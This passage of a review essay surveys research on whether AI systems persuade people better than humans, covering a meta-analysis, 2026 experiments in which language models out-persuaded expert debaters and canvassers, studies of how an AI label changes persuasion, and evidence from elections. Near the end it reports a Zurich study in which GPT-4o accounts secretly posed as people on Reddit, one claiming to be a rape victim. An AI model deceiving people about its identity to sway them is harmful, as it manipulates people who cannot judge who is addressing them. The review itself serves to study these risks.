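Zhou and colleagues pooled 146 studies of people interacting with a human or an artificial partner. They included only studies in which the two partners performed equally well, so better arguments could not give the AI an advantage. Their category closest to persuasion, social alignment, includes both taking a partner's advice and behavior such as copying a partner's movements. The difference between human and artificial partners in this category was −0.004, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.09, and the data favored "no difference" by about 19 to 1. This agrees well with the 2023 result for actual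 behavior.

People rated artificial partners as less competent (−0.46) and less likeable (−0.35) than human ones, which fits less well with the 2023 result for perceptions. They also behaved less generously toward artificial partners (−0.65), for example by sharing less money in economic games. So people may follow a machine's advice as readily as a person's while thinking less of the machine and treating it worse.

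Zhou and colleagues also tested whether participants' age and gender changed the results, and found no robust effect of either. This does not support Huang and Wang's finding that AI did especially badly with people aged 25 to 40, but it does not test that finding directly, because a steady trend with average age, which is what Zhou and colleagues looked for, could miss a disadvantage confined to the middle of the range. They searched for studies in February 2024, and none of the experiments with generative AI that they found met their criteria.

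## 2026: AI beats expert persuaders, and what that changes

In the experiments up to 2025, language models mostly competed with ordinary participants. For *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited the strongest human persuaders they could find and paid them to win. The team, largely from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting data. The paper came out in June, and a November revision, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, added a follow-up survey.

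The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy or raise the state pension age. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The AI persuaders were six language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by supplying information.

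### The human opponents

The weakest opponents were ordinary people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. To find better ones, the researchers held a four-round tournament with 1,154 contestants and invited roughly the top tenth back. They also hired professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and 56 competitive debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which positions to argue, and the other groups had to argue the same ones.

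Every group except the ordinary participants competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned roughly £8 to £10 per conversation, depending on how they did relative to the AI. The results from the June version, in points on the 100-point scale, were:

| Human persuaders | Hourly pay and preparation | Effect compared with control | AI's lead (95% confidence interval) |
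|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | £12; none | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 tournament winners | £24; about 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140; a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| 56 elite debaters | £30; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30; about 8 more hours | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

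Even the best human persuaders seem to have done worse than the AI. In the first two experiments, the highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 points, against an average of 13.9 for the AI. The statistical method pulls individual estimates toward the group's average, which could hide an exceptional persuader. But without that adjustment, only three of 318 estimates were nominally better than the AI's, and chance alone would produce about 16.

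The AI's 4.6-point lead over the debaters is not enormous. If attitudes on this scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is only a guess, the lead is about 0.15 standard deviations over the debaters and about 0.27 over ordinary people. The lead over the debaters would then fall within the range of effects that Hölbling and colleagues' 2025 meta-analysis implied, but AI had not beaten persuaders this skilled before.

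### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practice against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how much each of their old conversations had changed the other person's view. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the gain may be due to chance.

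Handicapping the AI worked much better. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and spent about 95 seconds on each, while the AI averaged 294 words and answered almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. That is precise enough to call a tie, because it rules out a gap of even two points in either direction.

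Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI persuades better because it gives people more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when restricted, and the groups that made more claims were also more persuasive. This explanation is plausible, but the restriction changed the length, speed and content of the messages together, so we can't tell whether the number of claims was the cause. Making more claims also doesn't mean making more true ones, since some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

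The chat interface probably helped the AI too. Nobody could paste text, and the human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers would respond faster and might close some of the gap.

### The donation experiment

The fourth experiment measured behavior through donations to Save the Children. People had a written conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, who tried to raise money for the charity, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023.

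People gave 17.2 pence more than the control group after talking to Claude and 6.4 pence more after talking to a canvasser. Claude's effect was therefore 10.8 pence larger (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 15.1) and nearly three times the canvassers' effect. The ratio is less certain than the difference because the confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 0.0 to 12.8 pence. In the November revision, the difference is 14.7 pence and the ratio is above three.

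In September 2026 the researchers invited all participants to a follow-up survey, typically four to ten months after the conversations. The effects on attitudes had faded substantially for both AI and human persuaders. People who had taken part in the donation experiment got a new £1 bonus, and the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

### What this changes about the 2023 result

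These four experiments made a much narrower comparison than the mixed pool of studies in Huang and Wang's meta-analysis did. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only language models in conversation, against people who were trying hard to win. Their main outcomes were changes in attitude and actual donations, not ratings of credibility or quality.

These results show that current models persuade strangers better than humans do in text conversations, so one common reading of the 2023 paper, that AI and humans are about equally persuasive, no longer holds there. The donation result also shows that AI can influence behavior more than humans do when people are able to reply, an advantage Huang and Wang did not find in their older pool of studies. None of the four experiments used behavioral intentions as its main outcome, so Huang and Wang's finding that AI is weaker on intentions remains untested.

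The experiments also don't show how labeling the AI as an AI affects persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell people whether their partner was an AI, or ask whether they thought it was. Many people probably guessed, since a person can't write 294 words in under a second. Most people who debated GPT-4 in Salvi and colleagues' experiment also guessed correctly.

This complicates the tie as well. People rated the restricted AI as 7.5 points more human-like than the unrestricted one, so slowing the AI may have changed who people thought they were talking to. Believing their partner was a machine would explain some of the unrestricted AI's advantage if it makes people more open to persuasion, but would have reduced that advantage if it makes them less open.

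### Whether it helps to be known as an AI

Two sets of experiments from 2026 used a language model on both sides of the comparison and changed only what people believed about it, but they reached opposite conclusions.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on everyday matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants thought they were chatting with either an AI or another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial view. People argued less and moved further toward the model's position when they thought they were chatting with an AI.

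Tomaino's explanation is that people like to argue with someone whose mind they might change, and most think an AI's mind is fixed. Arguing makes people come up with reasons for what they already believe, so those who don't argue are easier to persuade. The researchers tested this by changing the supposed cause, which gives much stronger evidence than a correlation. Tomaino reports that when they described the AI as persuadable, or gave participants the goal of persuading their partner, people argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The AI also lost its advantage when it sent a one-way message. Huang and Wang found nearly the reverse for behavior, with an AI advantage only in one-way communication.

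Tomaino's account gives no effect sizes, so the advantage may be small. The model was also instructed to present itself as either a person or an AI, which could have changed its writing as well as its label.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) deals with a much more sensitive subject. The researchers recruited people in the US and UK with negative attitudes toward COVID-19 vaccines and asked each to describe a conspiracy theory about the disease that they believed. Claude Sonnet 4 then argued against it for three rounds. Some participants knew that their partner was an AI, while others thought it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. In both conditions, the researchers used the same prompts and had the model rewrite its answers in a human-like tone.

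Among the 554 people in the final sample, confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points out of 100 under the AI label and about 13 under the human label. The gap was 5.9 points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 9.2), or 0.30 standard deviations. Ballot and colleagues had predicted a larger drop under the AI label, partly because they expected people to argue less with a machine. Participants reported slightly more counterarguing under the AI label, although the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.06). They also saw the AI as less neutral and more threatening to their freedom to decide.

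The size of this gap is doubtful. The researchers excluded 87 people who suspected that their "human" partner was a machine, roughly a third of those whose partner was labeled human. The AI group had no equivalent exclusion. The excluded people resembled the rest in age, education and initial belief, but they may have been more skeptical and so harder to persuade. On the pessimistic assumption that none of them changed their minds, including them would cut the gap from about 6 points to less than 2.

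An older experiment with almost the same method found no effect of the label. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about conspiracy theories and other poorly supported beliefs, and introduced it as either an AI or an "expert". The data favored a model in which neither the label nor a human-like tone mattered, by a Bayes factor of about 518,000 to one. Boissin and colleagues considered this consistent with Huang and Wang's null result. But calling the partner an "expert" raises its status as well as suggesting that it is human, and only 45% of the people given that label clearly described their partner as human.

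Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons their result differs from that of Boissin and colleagues: people care more about who is advising them when their health is at stake, and the public has become warier of chatbots. The first could also help reconcile their result with Tomaino's. Few people care much about the best time to exercise, so an AI label may mainly make them less inclined to argue. Someone who believes in a COVID-19 conspiracy may instead wonder whose interests the AI serves. This is speculation, because the two projects also differed in their participants, their cover stories and the kind of human the AI pretended to be. An experiment that randomly assigned both the topic and the label would test this properly.

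### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were paid volunteers who had already agreed to a conversation. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them. Simon cites Chen and colleagues' estimate that a language model costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, which is a useful but modest saving.

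Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in that November's US midterm elections and found very little. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that only 1.7% responded. If everyone who responded moved by 14 points, about as far as people did in the laboratory, the average shift across all the voters texted would be only about 0.24 points.

This is good evidence that a persuasive chatbot can have little influence, but it doesn't compare AI with humans. Voters may ignore texts from human volunteers just as often, and Tadepalli gives no response rate for those texts.

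Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weaker evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and AI-generated advertisements are different from conversations.

Tadepalli relies on Hölbling and colleagues' meta-analysis of language models for the earlier research, and uses that paper's combined analysis of model, format and topic to explain why newer models in live conversation are more persuasive. That combined analysis may be overfitted.

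The donation experiment answers the objection that people might change their ratings without changing what they do. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) replies that we may learn little about real donations from fractions of a pound. The experiment also removed the hardest part of a canvasser's job, getting a stranger to stop and listen. Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this. They note that long written conversations are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and that their results may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust.

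Linch describes one test outside the laboratory. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to challenge them. The accounts were about as persuasive as users at the 98th percentile. However, they didn't have to compete for attention, because the posters had asked for arguments. The accounts also lied about who they were, with one posing as a rape victim, and an openly labeled AI might have done worse.

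Chatbots that people already use may also have less trouble getting attention. Ballot and colleagues point out that millions of people choose to talk to them every day. A company that wanted its assistant to promote a view would not need anyone to answer a text message, so the low response rate in the midterms is little evidence of how much influence the company could have.
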